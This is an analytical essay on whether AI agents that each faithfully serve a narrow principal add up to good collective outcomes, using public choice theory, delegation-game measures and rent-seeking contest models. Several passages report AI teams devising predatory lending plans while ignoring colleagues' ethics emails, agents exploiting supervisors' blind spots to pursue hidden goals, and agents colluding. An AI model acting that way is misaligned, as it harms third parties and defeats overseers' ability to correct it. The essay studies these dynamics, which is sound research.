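# Collective outcomes when many AI systems each serve their own principal faithfully

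## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what the person or organisation using it wants. Achieving this would still leave open what happens to a society in which many people, firms and pressure groups each have such a system and want conflicting things. Economists have long studied the human version of this problem in public choice theory and the theory of collective action.

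Take a regional air-quality board that proposes a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The gas utility would lose $40 million a year in profit. A million households would get cleaner air, worth $60 a year to each of them even after the extra cost of new appliances. A tenants' union likes the clean air but fears that landlords will add the cost of new heating to the rent. (The figures are invented.)

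Everyone has an AI system that does exactly what its user asks. The utility's system finds each weak point in the board's cost estimates, drafts a long technical objection and a lawsuit to follow it, and writes to customers who might oppose the fee. The union's system drafts an amendment to stop landlords passing the cost on. A household's system, if anyone asks it, explains that the rule is worth about $60 a year to the family and that one more comment will hardly change the vote, so most families don't comment. The utility's case dominates the record, and the board drops the rule. The region gives up $60 million a year to save the utility $40 million, even though no system malfunctioned.

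A real board faced something similar in June 2025, when Southern California's air regulator voted 7–5 against fees that would have started at $100 for a gas furnace and $50 for a gas water heater. SoCalGas, the local gas utility, had warned the board of "significant burdens for consumers" in its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Rule 1111 and Rule 1121* (2024). More than 20,000 opposing comments then arrived through CiviClick, which sells an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The board normally receives a handful of comments on an agenda item. The case is an imperfect example of faithful service because it remains unclear how CiviClick used AI and who paid. Also, when the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed authors, three of the five who answered knew nothing of the messages. The invented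 case leaves out these complications to show what trouble remains when every system works as its user intends.

### Faithful agents and narrow principals

A principal is the person, firm or group that an AI system acts for. A faithful agent is an AI system that competently pursues its principal's actual aims and has no conflicting aims of its own.

Faithfulness is a demanding standard. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) breaks delegation into three steps: the principal works out what she wants, she conveys it to the system, and the system turns it into the right actions. An agent is faithful only if all three go well. The definition also excludes assistants that quietly serve the interests of developers, platforms or advertisers alongside those of their users. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) calls these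 other parties "shadow principals". Some commercial products would probably fail the standard for that reason alone. Assuming faithfulness anyway isolates any problem that would remain even if every system met the standard.

A principal is narrow if its aims leave out most of the people its actions affect, even if it means them no harm. The utility is an obvious example. The tenants' union is also narrow because it looks after its own members and not homeowners across town, and a household choosing a furnace is narrow in a small way.

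Korinek and Balwit give an example in which the type of alignment failure depends on what the principal cares about. Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network, and it makes its users more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed him, because the goal he gave it left out something he cared about. Korinek and Balwit call this a failure of direct alignment (with the operator's goals). If Mark sees the polarisation and carries on, the system has served him well but harmed other people, which they call a failure of social alignment (with the goals of society, counting everyone affected). LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes the more general point that a system can be transparent and perform almost perfectly, and still serve one group at the expense of others.

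The collective outcome is what all the principals and their agents bring about together. In the gas case, it includes what happens to the rule, who gains and loses from it, and how much everyone spent on the argument.

### Some terms from economics

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. For example, when a family buys a gas furnace, the neighbours breathe the fumes. Externalities are not always wrong. A firm that improves its product takes sales from its rival, and Korinek and Balwit point out that societies generally allow this as long as consumers benefit and the firm obeys the law.

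Clean air is a *public good*, which means that nobody can stop a neighbour from breathing it and one person's breathing leaves just as much for the rest. Each household can therefore hope to leave the campaigning for it to others, which economists call free-riding. Munger (2026), in an Econlib essay on public choice, quotes David Hume's eighteenth-century observation that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the others.

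An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Dropping the rule fails this test. Leaving the union aside, suppose every household paid the utility $50 a year to accept the rule. The utility would collect $50 million against a loss of $40 million, and each household would keep $10 of its $60, so both sides would be better off than with no rule. Adopting the rule without any payment would also be efficient. The two arrangements divide the money very differently, and Pareto efficiency doesn't determine which division is fairer.

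Nobody arranges those $50 payments because of *transaction costs*, the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal. The rule is worth $20 million a year more to the households than it costs the utility, or $20 per household. If signing up a household and collecting its money costs more than $20 a year, the bargain is not worth making.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing its own choice alone. Such an equilibrium can be wasteful. Suppose the utility and the union each spend $1 million on rival studies that cancel each other out. Both would gain if both stopped. But if either stopped alone, it would lose the vote, which would cost it far more than $1 million, so both keep paying.

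Economists use *rent* to mean income from a privilege, beyond what would keep the recipient supplying the good. Suppose the board words its rule so that only one manufacturer's heat pump qualifies, which lets the manufacturer charge $300 more than the lowest price it would accept. That $300 is rent. Spending money to get that wording, when it could have gone toward a better heat pump, is rent-seeking.

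Finally, the utility's $40 million is a *concentrated interest*, a large stake held by few parties. The households' $60 million is a *diffuse interest*, a larger total split among so many people that hardly anyone will give up an evening for their share.

### What public choice theory assumes

Public choice theory applies the methods of economics to politics. James Buchanan, one of its founders, called it "politics without romance", and by romance he meant the belief that people who enter public life put aside their private concerns and work for the common good. According to Shughart's Econlib entry on public choice, the theory instead assumes that voters support whatever they think will make them better off. They know little about most issues, because a single vote almost never decides an election and studying the issues takes time. Politicians want to win elections. Officials want to advance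 their careers, and in early versions of the theory they also try to get the largest budget they can.

In this theory, only individuals make choices, not groups. An interest group forms only if its members overcome free-riding, which is easier for small groups whose members each have a lot at stake. This is how the theory explains why American farmers obtained subsidies and textile makers obtained trade barriers at the expense of far more numerous consumers. Shughart argues that neither measure would pass on its own, but both pass because representatives of farm states and textile states trade votes.

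Shughart and Munger differ on how selfish people have to be for these ideas to work. Shughart describes people as guided "chiefly" by self-interest. Munger thinks that motives are mixed, and equally so in a legislature and a shop, so that differences in behaviour come from the information and incentives in each setting. The stricter assumption has a well-known problem explaining why people vote. If voting is almost never worth the effort to the voter, hardly anyone should do it, yet Shughart concedes that the real puzzle about American turnout is why it is so high. The question about AI needs only the weaker assumption that motives are mixed. A charity's agent can serve a generous cause faithfully and still ignore everyone outside that cause.

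Munger also puts transaction costs at the centre of the theory. Legislators, committee chairs and professional lobbyists can bargain because they know one another, deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a broken promise. Millions of citizens cannot easily assemble, follow the details or hold anyone to a deal. The theory bears directly on AI because AI systems could lower these costs for citizens, lobbyists or both.

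Shughart concludes that electing better people will not by itself produce much better government, because the newcomers face the same rules and incentives as the people they replaced. The worry about AI is nearly the same, that faithful agents will not by themselves produce much better collective outcomes if the rules and incentives stay the same.

### How the question came up in AI research

Most early technical work on AI safety dealt with a system that fails to do what its principal wants, rather than with the combined effects of many systems that succeed. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, observed that much of the field assumed one human and one machine. They sorted cases by the number of each, from single/single delegation (one human stakeholder, one AI system) to multi/multi (many of both), and counted a well-organised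 institution as a single human. Their "multiplicity thesis" predicts that single/single delegation will not last, because soon after someone learns to delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, its makers will have reason to sell copies, and other research groups will try to reproduce it.

Critch and Krueger gave both a hopeful and a gloomy answer to whether people would then manage to coordinate, and did not choose between them. As grounds for hope, they cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, which countries signed only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also cited a discouraging example, the "flash crash" of May 2010, a sudden stock-market plunge that they attributed to competing traders' algorithms. Their subject was human extinction. The gas case is less drastic but has the same multi/multi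 structure.

Korinek and Balwit drew their distinction between direct and social alignment in 2022. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) approaches the problem through the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Kolt argues that aligning one agent with one person is too narrow a goal because it ignores harm to third parties. An AI agent that runs an online shop, for example, might discriminate unfairly on price or buy stock whose production does severe environmental damage. Lawyers have long known that delegation increases such risks, because a principal with agents can do more. Kolt wants agents to promote a wider range of interests than their user's, but leaves open the hard questions of whose interests to include and how to weigh them.

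*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) puts the point in a heading, "Alignment is Not Enough". It separates miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and from collusion, where agents cooperate when they should not, as in price-fixing. Its definition of conflict includes any outcome short of Pareto efficiency among parties whose interests partly overlap, so it covers lawsuits and overfished lakes as well as wars, and it would also cover the gas board's decision. In one deliberately trivial example, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Each assistant serves its user very well, but if enough of them do this, nobody can find a table.

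Two similar-sounding problems differ from this one. In the first, an organisation's own team of agents goes wrong together, for example when one agent in a chain that processes insurance claims passes an error to the next. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls this setting "singular governance" because one organisation has authority over every agent and can correct the whole. Nobody has that authority over the systems of the utility, the union and a million households. In the second, AI companies lobby governments about AI law, possibly using only human lobbyists. In the gas case, AI systems do the lobbying, and the law could be about something other than AI, such as furnaces or fishing quotas.

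### Two expectations

People who accept that faithful agents are coming expect very different things from them. Some expect the same interest-group politics, but automated. The utility, which already had the motive and the money to fight the rule, could now fight every rule at every stage for much less money, and its opponents would have to match it or lose. Households would still stay out because each has only $60 at stake. Stocker and Lehr describe the commercial equivalent, an arms race for better bots that favours whoever has more computing power, data and skill, and wastes money on improving bargaining positions.

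The other expectation is that AI systems will lower the cost of $20 per household that prevented a deal. If a system can find the other parties, negotiate and collect payment for a few cents, the deal becomes worth arranging, and the households and the utility can split the $20 million. Hammond and colleagues see some basis for this hope, since AI systems could search through more possible settlements than people can, monitor agreements and mediate. They add that the selfish incentives behind a conflict also give each side a reason to use AI to get ahead of the other. Stocker and Lehr, writing about online markets, raise both possibilities and expect the balance to vary so much between markets that nobody can forecast it reliably.

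## Does faithful service to each add up to a good result for all?

The gloomier expectation, that faithful agents will simply automate interest-group politics, rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Every AI system is a faithful agent.
2. The principals' aims leave out some of the costs they impose on others.
3. Neither the principals nor their agents can make binding agreements.

A faithful agent ranks outcomes exactly as its principal does, so replacing principals with their agents changes neither the payoffs nor the Nash equilibria. If a game has several equilibria, the agents might settle on a different one than the principals would have. But if the principals would have reached a bad equilibrium by acting for themselves, their agents can reach it too, and it can be bad for every principal. How often this happens depends on the situation.

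### Ten firms in a valley

Suppose ten firms share a valley, and each has an AI agent that serves it faithfully. A firm that emits gains 3, but every firm, including the emitter, loses 1 from the damage. Emitting therefore leaves a firm 2 better off than abstaining, whatever the other nine do, so all ten agents emit. Each firm gains 3 and loses 10, ending at −7, when it would have ended at 0 if all ten had abstained.

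More competent agents make this outcome slightly worse. If each agent had a one-in-ten chance of abstaining by mistake, nine firms would emit on average, and the average firm would end at −6.3. Agents that made fewer such mistakes would bring the average closer to −7. An agent that abstained on purpose to spare the other nine firms would leave its own firm 2 worse off, and it would no longer be faithful unless its firm also wanted to spare them.

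Agents can also change the game by making some moves easier. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) note in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* that even an AI system that only reduces its user's effort can leave the user worse off. In one of their examples, a professor recommends a student who is equally likely to be typical or strong. Writing a glowing letter takes effort that lowers the professor's payoff by 4. The professor gains 10 if an employer hires a strong student and 6 if it hires a typical one. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 2 from hiring a typical one.

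In the equilibrium where letters matter, the employer hires two-thirds of the students who have glowing letters. At that rate the professor gains nothing by exaggerating, because getting a weak student hired is worth 6 to the professor, and two-thirds of 6 is 4, the cost of the letter. A strong student's letter is worth about 2.7 to the professor after costs. If an AI system cuts the cost of a letter to 1, the employer has to trust letters less and hires only one in six of the students who have glowing letters. The professor's gain from a strong student then falls to about 0.7.

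### Do agents serve faithfully, and do principals ignore others?

Real agents may well fail the first premise. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, note that an AI agent's supervisor cannot easily see what the agent has read, what its internal parameters compute, and often how it reasoned. If the agent also has goals of its own, it can exploit what the supervisor cannot see. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a more ordinary failure. Nobody can spell out all their preferences in advance, so an agent that shops for someone must guess some of them.

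Neither failure offers much comfort about the collective outcome. A firm whose agent secretly wastes its budget still has nine neighbours who emit.

The second premise is more open to challenge, because people often do care about others. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation with AI help, found that people allocating resources put social equity ahead of Pareto efficiency. A faithful agent would act on that concern too. In the valley, a little concern would be enough to stop a firm from emitting. Emitting nets a firm 2 and does 9 of damage to the others, so a firm would abstain if it counted its neighbours' losses at more than 22 cents on the dollar. The gas utility has $40 million at stake against the households' $60 million, so it would have to count a household's dollar at more than 67 cents to act differently.

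Concern for others may also weaken when people delegate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, reports that several studies have linked delegation to more selfish behaviour and even cheating. A preference for fair shares among the people taking part also does nothing for those who are absent. Altruism probably makes the second premise false in some small groups, where people can see whom they affect, but it seems a weak reason to expect the utility to give way.

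### Binding agreements and commitment

Suppose four of the ten firms could make a binding agreement not to emit. Each would give up 3 and avoid 4 in damage, so all four would be better off even if the other six kept emitting. But the six would end up at −3 each and the four at −6, so every firm would prefer that others sign. According to Coase's theorem, parties with clear legal rights and no transaction costs would still bargain to an efficient outcome. The third premise therefore depends on transaction costs, which AI could change.

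Delegation can also create commitments without any agreement. Hadfield and Koh trace the idea to Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that a negotiator can gain by sending an agent with different incentives. Later work, such as Fershtman and Judd's 1987 analysis of price competition, developed it. The usual advice is to send someone less desperate for a deal than you are. Human agents have their own preferences, which limits the principal's options, but a principal could in theory give an AI agent almost any preferences.

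Hadfield and Koh suggest modelling this as a "preference selection game", in which people first choose their agents' goals and the agents then bargain. They warn of a race to the bottom. Say two firms have 100 to divide and get nothing without a deal. If one sends an agent that refuses anything below 70, the other does best to accept 30. If both send such agents, no split satisfies them and the 100 is lost. These agents fit the definition of faithfulness awkwardly, because during the talks each turns down offers that its principal would gladly take, even though its principal chose it to do so.

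Commitment can support cooperation as well as undermine it. In Moshe Tennenholtz's "program equilibrium" (2004), which Hadfield and Koh also describe, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it moves. Cooperation then becomes an equilibrium even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both end up worse off if both do. The same method works in the valley if every firm submits the program "abstain if all ten programs are identical to this one, otherwise emit". All ten firms then end at 0. If one firm submits anything else, the other nine emit and that firm gets −7 at best.

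This is the strongest objection to the argument, because it shows that agents can reach outcomes their principals cannot. But each firm must be able to verify that the displayed program is the one running, and the firms must still settle on the better program, since "always emit" remains an equilibrium. If the damage fell on households outside the valley's ten firms, the firms would have no reason to submit a cooperative program.

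Experiments on delegation give the idea some support. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* reviews experiments in which handing decisions to an autonomous agent worked as a commitment. It kept people from changing course halfway through a game and dampened their emotional reactions to what others did. The review also reports greater selfishness elsewhere, so delegation appears to have both good and bad effects.

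### Measuring alignment and cooperation separately

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) formalize the distinction between serving one's principal and getting along with other agents. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, only the agents act, and principals and agents may value outcomes differently. The paper defines four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

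| Measure | What it captures | Value for the ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | 1 |
| Individual capability | How close an agent comes to its best reply to the other agents' choices | 1 |
| Collective alignment | How closely each agent's preferences match the goal of maximising the agents' total welfare | about 0.21 |
| Collective capability | How much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents manage to close | 0 |

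To compare preferences, they first rescale everyone's payoffs, because multiplying a person's scores by ten changes none of that person's choices. Individual alignment is then 1 minus half the distance between the agent's rescaled payoffs and the principal's. It equals 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. (The 0.21 follows from the rescaling they use in their experiments.)

Perfect individual alignment and capability provably guarantee almost nothing about the principals' welfare. For example, two firms, each served by a faithful agent, might get 99 each if both hold back and 1 each if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 100. Whatever the other firm does, a firm gets 1 less by holding back, so neither agent holds back. Each firm then gets 98 less than if both had held back, out of a possible range of 100. With different payoffs, the loss can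 be arbitrarily close to the full range.

Their main theorem puts a ceiling on the principals' loss, meaning how far their average payoff falls short of the best achievable average. In simplified notation:

loss ≤ M + r × [E + (1 − C) × G] + R

- M grows with the misalignment between agents and their own principals.
- E is the welfare that the agents' individual errors could cost.
- C is collective capability, and G is the gap between the best outcome and the worst Nash equilibrium.
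- r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units, and R is a remainder that disappears if the conversion rate is the same for every pair.

For the ten firms, M, E, R and C are 0, r is 1 and G is 7. The ceiling is therefore 7, which is exactly what each firm loses. Ordinary alignment research works on M, which is already 0 here.

Even the most skilful cooperation cannot give every principal its preferred outcome. Each firm would most like to emit alone and collect 2, but ten firms cannot all emit alone, and the best average they can reach is 0. Sourbut and colleagues show that low collective alignment makes a large gap of this kind possible.

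Even perfectly aligned agents that cooperate perfectly are guaranteed only to reach a Pareto-efficient outcome for their principals, which may fall well short of the highest total welfare.

 

The collective result also depends on how much weight the agents' joint plan gives to each principal. Suppose the ten agents cooperate fully but count one firm's payoff five times as heavily as anyone else's. They will let only that firm emit, so it gets 2 and the other nine get −1 each. Any change that helped another firm would hurt the favoured one, yet the total payoff is −7, compared with 0 if no firm emitted.

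Sourbut and colleagues also simulated small random games, varying one measure at a time and holding the others at 0.9. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure. Alignment affected welfare more than capability did, which they attribute to coordination being easy in small games. Their model leaves out how principals respond to one another's choice of agent, so it does not cover the race to the bottom. It also averages welfare over principals only, so a household with no agent would not be counted.

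Collective capability builds on an older idea, the *price of anarchy*, which measures what selfish play costs a group. Economists and computer scientists usually express it as the welfare in the worst equilibrium divided by the best achievable welfare. Take two self-driving cars that each value a motorway at 6 and a coast road at 2. If both choose the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast. Both take the motorway and get 3 each, a total of 6, while splitting up would give 8. The price of anarchy is 6/8, or 75%. (For the ten firms the best total is zero, so the ratio has no meaning and only the difference of 7 per firm is useful.)

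Some institutions limit the loss. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) considers AI agents that bid for a user's task. In a first-price auction, agents bid less than the task is worth to them to increase their profit, and a better agent that bids too low can lose to a worse one. Even so, the equilibrium achieves at least about 63% of the best possible welfare, and at least 86.5% if the bidders' values are independent. Selfish and competent agents can thus lose nearly all of the possible welfare in one game and at most about 37% in another, so the rules of the game matter at least as much as the agents.

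### When self-interest does add up

The best-known result on self-interest serving everyone is the first welfare theorem, under which every competitive market equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, lists its conditions. Markets must exist for everything that matters to people's welfare. Buyers and sellers must take prices as given. People must always want a little more of something. And nobody may harm others without compensating them.

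The valley fails the last of these conditions. If each firm had to pay 9 for the damage it does to the others, emitting would cost it 10 in total, and it would stop. A firm that gained 12 from emitting would pay and keep emitting, and its gain would exceed the damage.

Perrier restates the theorem for an economy with AI delegates. One of its requirements is that the principal's budget cover any cost that arises because the delegate's objective differs from the principal's welfare. A faithful delegate's objective does not differ, so this requirement is met automatically, but faithfulness does not affect the requirement about unpriced damage.

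Hadfield and Koh think AI shoppers could bring ordinary markets closer to the theorem's ideal by searching and comparing prices with little effort. The shoppers' mistakes would do little harm to prices if markets were large and the errors were independent and averaged zero. If many agents leaned toward the same marketplace, prices would stop reflecting what people want. Lobbying is much further from the ideal than shopping. When a utility's filing helps defeat a clean-air rule, no market makes the utility pay households for the clean air they lose.

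In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user can do well with several competing AI models when none of them is faithful. They imagine a doctor whose models each favour a different manufacturer's drugs. Averaging the models' goals cancels out these biases.

Their key condition, which generalises this example, is that some weighted average of the models' payoffs, plus a constant, is within a small error ε of the user's own payoff in every situation. (Geometrically, the user's payoff function lies close to the "convex hull" of the models' functions.) They prove that in every Nash equilibrium the user then does at most 2ε worse than with one perfectly aligned model. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, if the error were 0.05, the user would lose at most 0.1. The proof also assumes that the user responds in the same way whichever model gives her the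 ideal advice, which is true if that advice would reveal her best action.

If any one model switched to giving ideal advice, the user would do at least as well as with a perfectly aligned model. In equilibrium, no model gains by switching, so the weighted average of the models' payoffs cannot rise. That average nearly matches the user's payoff, so she could not gain much from the switch.

Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised. It assumes that the models can find the equilibrium of a very complex game, that the user draws the right conclusions from everything they tell her, and that there is only one user, or many who all want the same thing. The last assumption matters most here, because the theorem helps show that each user can be well served, but doesn't show that serving each one well is good for all. If each of the ten firms had its own competing suppliers of advice,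 each would learn more reliably that emitting is in its interest.

### What experiments on groups of AI agents show

Several recent papers say that aligned agents can produce bad collective results. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that an individual can meet its specification perfectly and still take part in harmful collective dynamics. The valley example shows that this is logically possible, but the experiments people cite as evidence for it mostly test something else.

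*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams on 12 business tasks, ten in consultancy and two in software. The teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from consumer lending. A single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics because it refused to target vulnerable borrowers. The team scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics with a plan aimed at low-income postcodes.

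The transcripts point to two causes. Agents with narrow tasks lost sight of the ethics of the whole problem, and some ignored emails from colleagues who raised concerns. This is a serious finding about teams, but all the agents worked toward the same client's goal, and none served a rival principal. The ethics gap was also much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, so Shen and colleagues do not treat the gap as a fixed property of teams.

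*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) is less directly relevant to the question. Its agents are copies of one language model with no principals to serve, and they choose between two opinions while seeing what the others think. The paper uses "misalignment" to mean that the group departs from its natural behaviour because the agents influence one another. One opinion pair that had shown this effect did not show it with one smaller model.

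*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites both studies under the heading "Aligned Agents Can Produce Misaligned Collectives", along with work on private communication between agents and on the order in which they speak. Großmann concedes that the studies define alignment differently and that "none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before interacting". Großmann's more modest claim, which the studies do support, is that safety training and shared goals do not guarantee good group behaviour.

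Structure also seems to matter when individual AI agents are unreliable. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) reports that such agents can produce reliable work as a group if the system separates their duties and has some agents check others' work. When the system wrote documentation about itself, its verification step rejected six drafts in a row because they contained plausible but unsupported claims.

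Game theory therefore supports the three-premise argument much more than these experiments do. A direct test would give several principals conflicting aims, check that each agent serves its own principal faithfully, and compare the outcome with what the principals achieve when they act for themselves. It would also have to count the losses of people whom no agent represents. Experiments in which agents draw on a shared resource come closer to this design than studies of teams or opinions.

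## Rent-seeking when lobbying effort becomes cheap

The ten firms in the valley lost by polluting one another's air. When principals fight over a political decision, they all also lose what they spend on the fight, including lawyers, studies and letters. AI could make all of these far cheaper, but the standard economic model of such contests predicts that total spending would stay the same.

### Why the fight can cost more than the privilege

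By the early 1960s, economists had estimated what monopolies and tariffs cost society, and the figures were surprisingly small. Arnold Harberger put the loss from American monopolies at 0.07% of national product. Gordon Tullock's 1967 paper *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* opens by quoting Robert Mundell's warning that such results would lead someone to conclude that economics had ceased to be important. Tullock thought the estimates left out the cost of obtaining a monopoly or tariff.

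The heat-pump manufacturer earns a rent of $300 per sale because of how the air-quality board worded its rule. If it sells 100,000 heat pumps a year, its rent totals $30 million. If the higher price also deters 10,000 households from buying, and each missing sale means an average loss of $150, those losses total $1.5 million. Economists traditionally counted only the $1.5 million, because the $30 million moves from buyers to the manufacturer and society as a whole doesn't lose it. But the manufacturer would pay almost $30 million for lawyers and lobbyists to secure that wording, and its competitors would pay to stop it or to get wording of their own, so the fight over the rule could cost society up to twenty times as much as the missing sales.

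In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003), Tullock described a firm that spends $99 to obtain a monopoly profit of $100. Its accounts show a profit of $1, so a statistician would see almost no monopoly. Tullock compared this to theft, where thieves invest in stealing and potential victims invest in stopping them. The stolen money only changes hands, but both sides have used up resources. Richard Posner's *Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* likewise argues that the chance of a monopoly profit draws in resources that could have produced something elsewhere.

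Anne Krueger arrived at the idea independently and named it in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), a study of import licences. Some governments allocated licences for materials in proportion to each firm's capacity, so a firm could profit from building a factory it didn't need. Krueger estimated that rents of all kinds came to 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and that import licences alone were worth about 15% of Turkey's national product in 1968. In her model, a quota that people compete for costs society as much as an equivalent tariff plus the whole value of the rents.

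*Dissipation* is the share of a contested rent that competitors use up in competing for it. Krueger's calculation implies dissipation of 100%, because she assumes that people keep joining the competition until it pays no better than farming. She added that her figures measure waste only if people compete for the licences.

### Tullock's contest

In 1980 Tullock proposed a model in which dissipation can be partial. Suppose *n* rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. Rival *i* produces xᵢ units of effort, such as pages of filings, at a cost of *c* each. Its chance of winning is

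xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

The exponent *r* measures how decisive effort is. If r is 0, effort makes no difference. If r is 1, the contest works like a lottery, and a firm that files 60% of the pages has a 60% chance of winning. If r is 2, the same firm has a 69% chance.

Write S for the sum in the denominator. Each rival chooses its effort to maximise V·xᵢʳ/S − c·xᵢ, its expected winnings minus its costs. At the best choice, one more unit of effort adds exactly as much to expected winnings as it costs:

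V · r · xᵢʳ⁻¹ · (S − xᵢʳ) / S² = c

In the symmetric equilibrium every rival chooses the same effort x, so S equals n·xʳ. Substituting this gives r(n − 1)V / (n²x) = c, and therefore

effort per rival = r(n − 1)V / (n²c)

total spending = n × c × effort per rival = rV(n − 1) / n

*The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, gives the same formula for effort. The cost c affects how much effort each rival makes but drops out of total spending. If two manufacturers compete for the $30 million rent and r is 1, each spends $7.5 million. If a page costs $100 to research and write, each files 75,000 pages. If AI cuts the cost to $1, each files 7.5 million pages, and they still spend $15 million between them for the same even chance of winning. This is a lobbying arms race, in which everyone's effort rises but relative positions stay the same, and the only people who notice a difference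 are those who have to read 100 times as many pages.

Spending does not change because the outcome depends only on the ratio of the firms' efforts. When pages become a hundred times cheaper for everyone, a firm that spends 60% of the dollars still files 60% of the pages, so each firm faces the same choice about how much to spend.

*Search Contests* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. Rivals pay for one attempt after another until they have something good enough to enter, much as a firm might have an AI system write draft after draft. The average number of attempts per rival is the prize divided by the product of the number of rivals and the cost of an attempt. Average total spending therefore equals the prize, whatever an attempt costs.

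### How decisive effort can be before the formula fails

The spending formula holds only if each rival does at least as well by competing as by staying out. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a rival's expected profit as V[1/n − r(n − 1)/n²], which is negative if r exceeds n/(n − 1). The limit on r is therefore 2 for two rivals and 1.5 for three, and it approaches 1 as the number of rivals grows.

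Above the limit, the formula implies that the rivals together spend more than the prize is worth. In equilibrium, they instead vary their effort at random, and their total spending averages exactly the value of the prize.

| Rivals | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | Highest r for the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 45% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 1.11 |

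(The percentages are dissipation, the share of the prize that the rivals spend.)

Tullock thought that rivals might regularly spend more in total than the prize is worth. In *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, Baye, Kovenock and De Vries showed that rivals can overspend in a particular contest, but not on average. In the extreme case where the biggest spender always wins, they overspend 44% to 50% of the time, depending on the number of rivals.

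Cheaper effort still leaves average spending unchanged above the limit, since the argument about ratios works for any r. That argument fails if officials respond to something other than ratios. In some of the models Corchón surveys, the chance of winning depends on the difference in effort. Suppose that each 1,000 pages a manufacturer files beyond its rival's total adds one percentage point to its chance of winning $30 million. That point is worth $300,000. At $400 a page, 1,000 pages cost $400,000, so neither side files any. If the price falls to $4 a page, they cost only $4,000, so both sides start filing and spending rises from zero.

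Luck can have a similar effect. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) includes a model with many contestants whose performance depends partly on chance and whose costs rise with the square of their effort. In that model, halving the cost of effort doubles total spending.

AI could also change how fast costs rise as a lobbying campaign grows. A human team probably costs more per page as it expands, because good lawyers are scarce, while a firm can run each additional copy of an AI system for about the same price. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the dissipation rate as (1/γ)(n − 1)/n when r is 1, there are n rivals, and effort x costs xᵞ. With two rivals, dissipation is 25% if costs rise with the square of effort (γ = 2) and 50% if every page costs the same (γ = 1). AI could therefore double the waste by making the hundredth brief as cheap as the first, even though cutting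 the cost of every brief by the same proportion would not change the dissipation rate.

### When one side's effort is cheaper

So far all the rivals have had the same costs. Now suppose there are two, r is 1, and AI lets one of them produce effort at a cost of 1 per unit while the other still pays 4. For each side, the value of a little more effort must equal its cost:

V·x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 1

V·x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)² = 4

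Dividing the second equation by the first shows that x₁ is four times x₂, so the side with cheaper effort wins 80% of the time. Solving for the amounts of effort gives x₁ = 0.16V and x₂ = 0.04V. Each side spends 0.16V, for a total of 0.32V, compared with 0.50V when effort costs both sides the same. In the heat-pump contest, total spending would fall from $15 million to $9.6 million.

Waste falls because the weaker side has less reason to lobby and the stronger side needs less effort to stay ahead. A lopsided contest therefore costs society less, but the weaker side's expected profit drops from 0.25V to 0.04V. The formulas in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) imply that when three rivals value the prize equally, one will stay out if its cost per unit of lobbying is at least the sum of the other two's costs. For example, if two manufacturers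 have AI and pay 1 per unit, a third that pays 2 or more will not compete.

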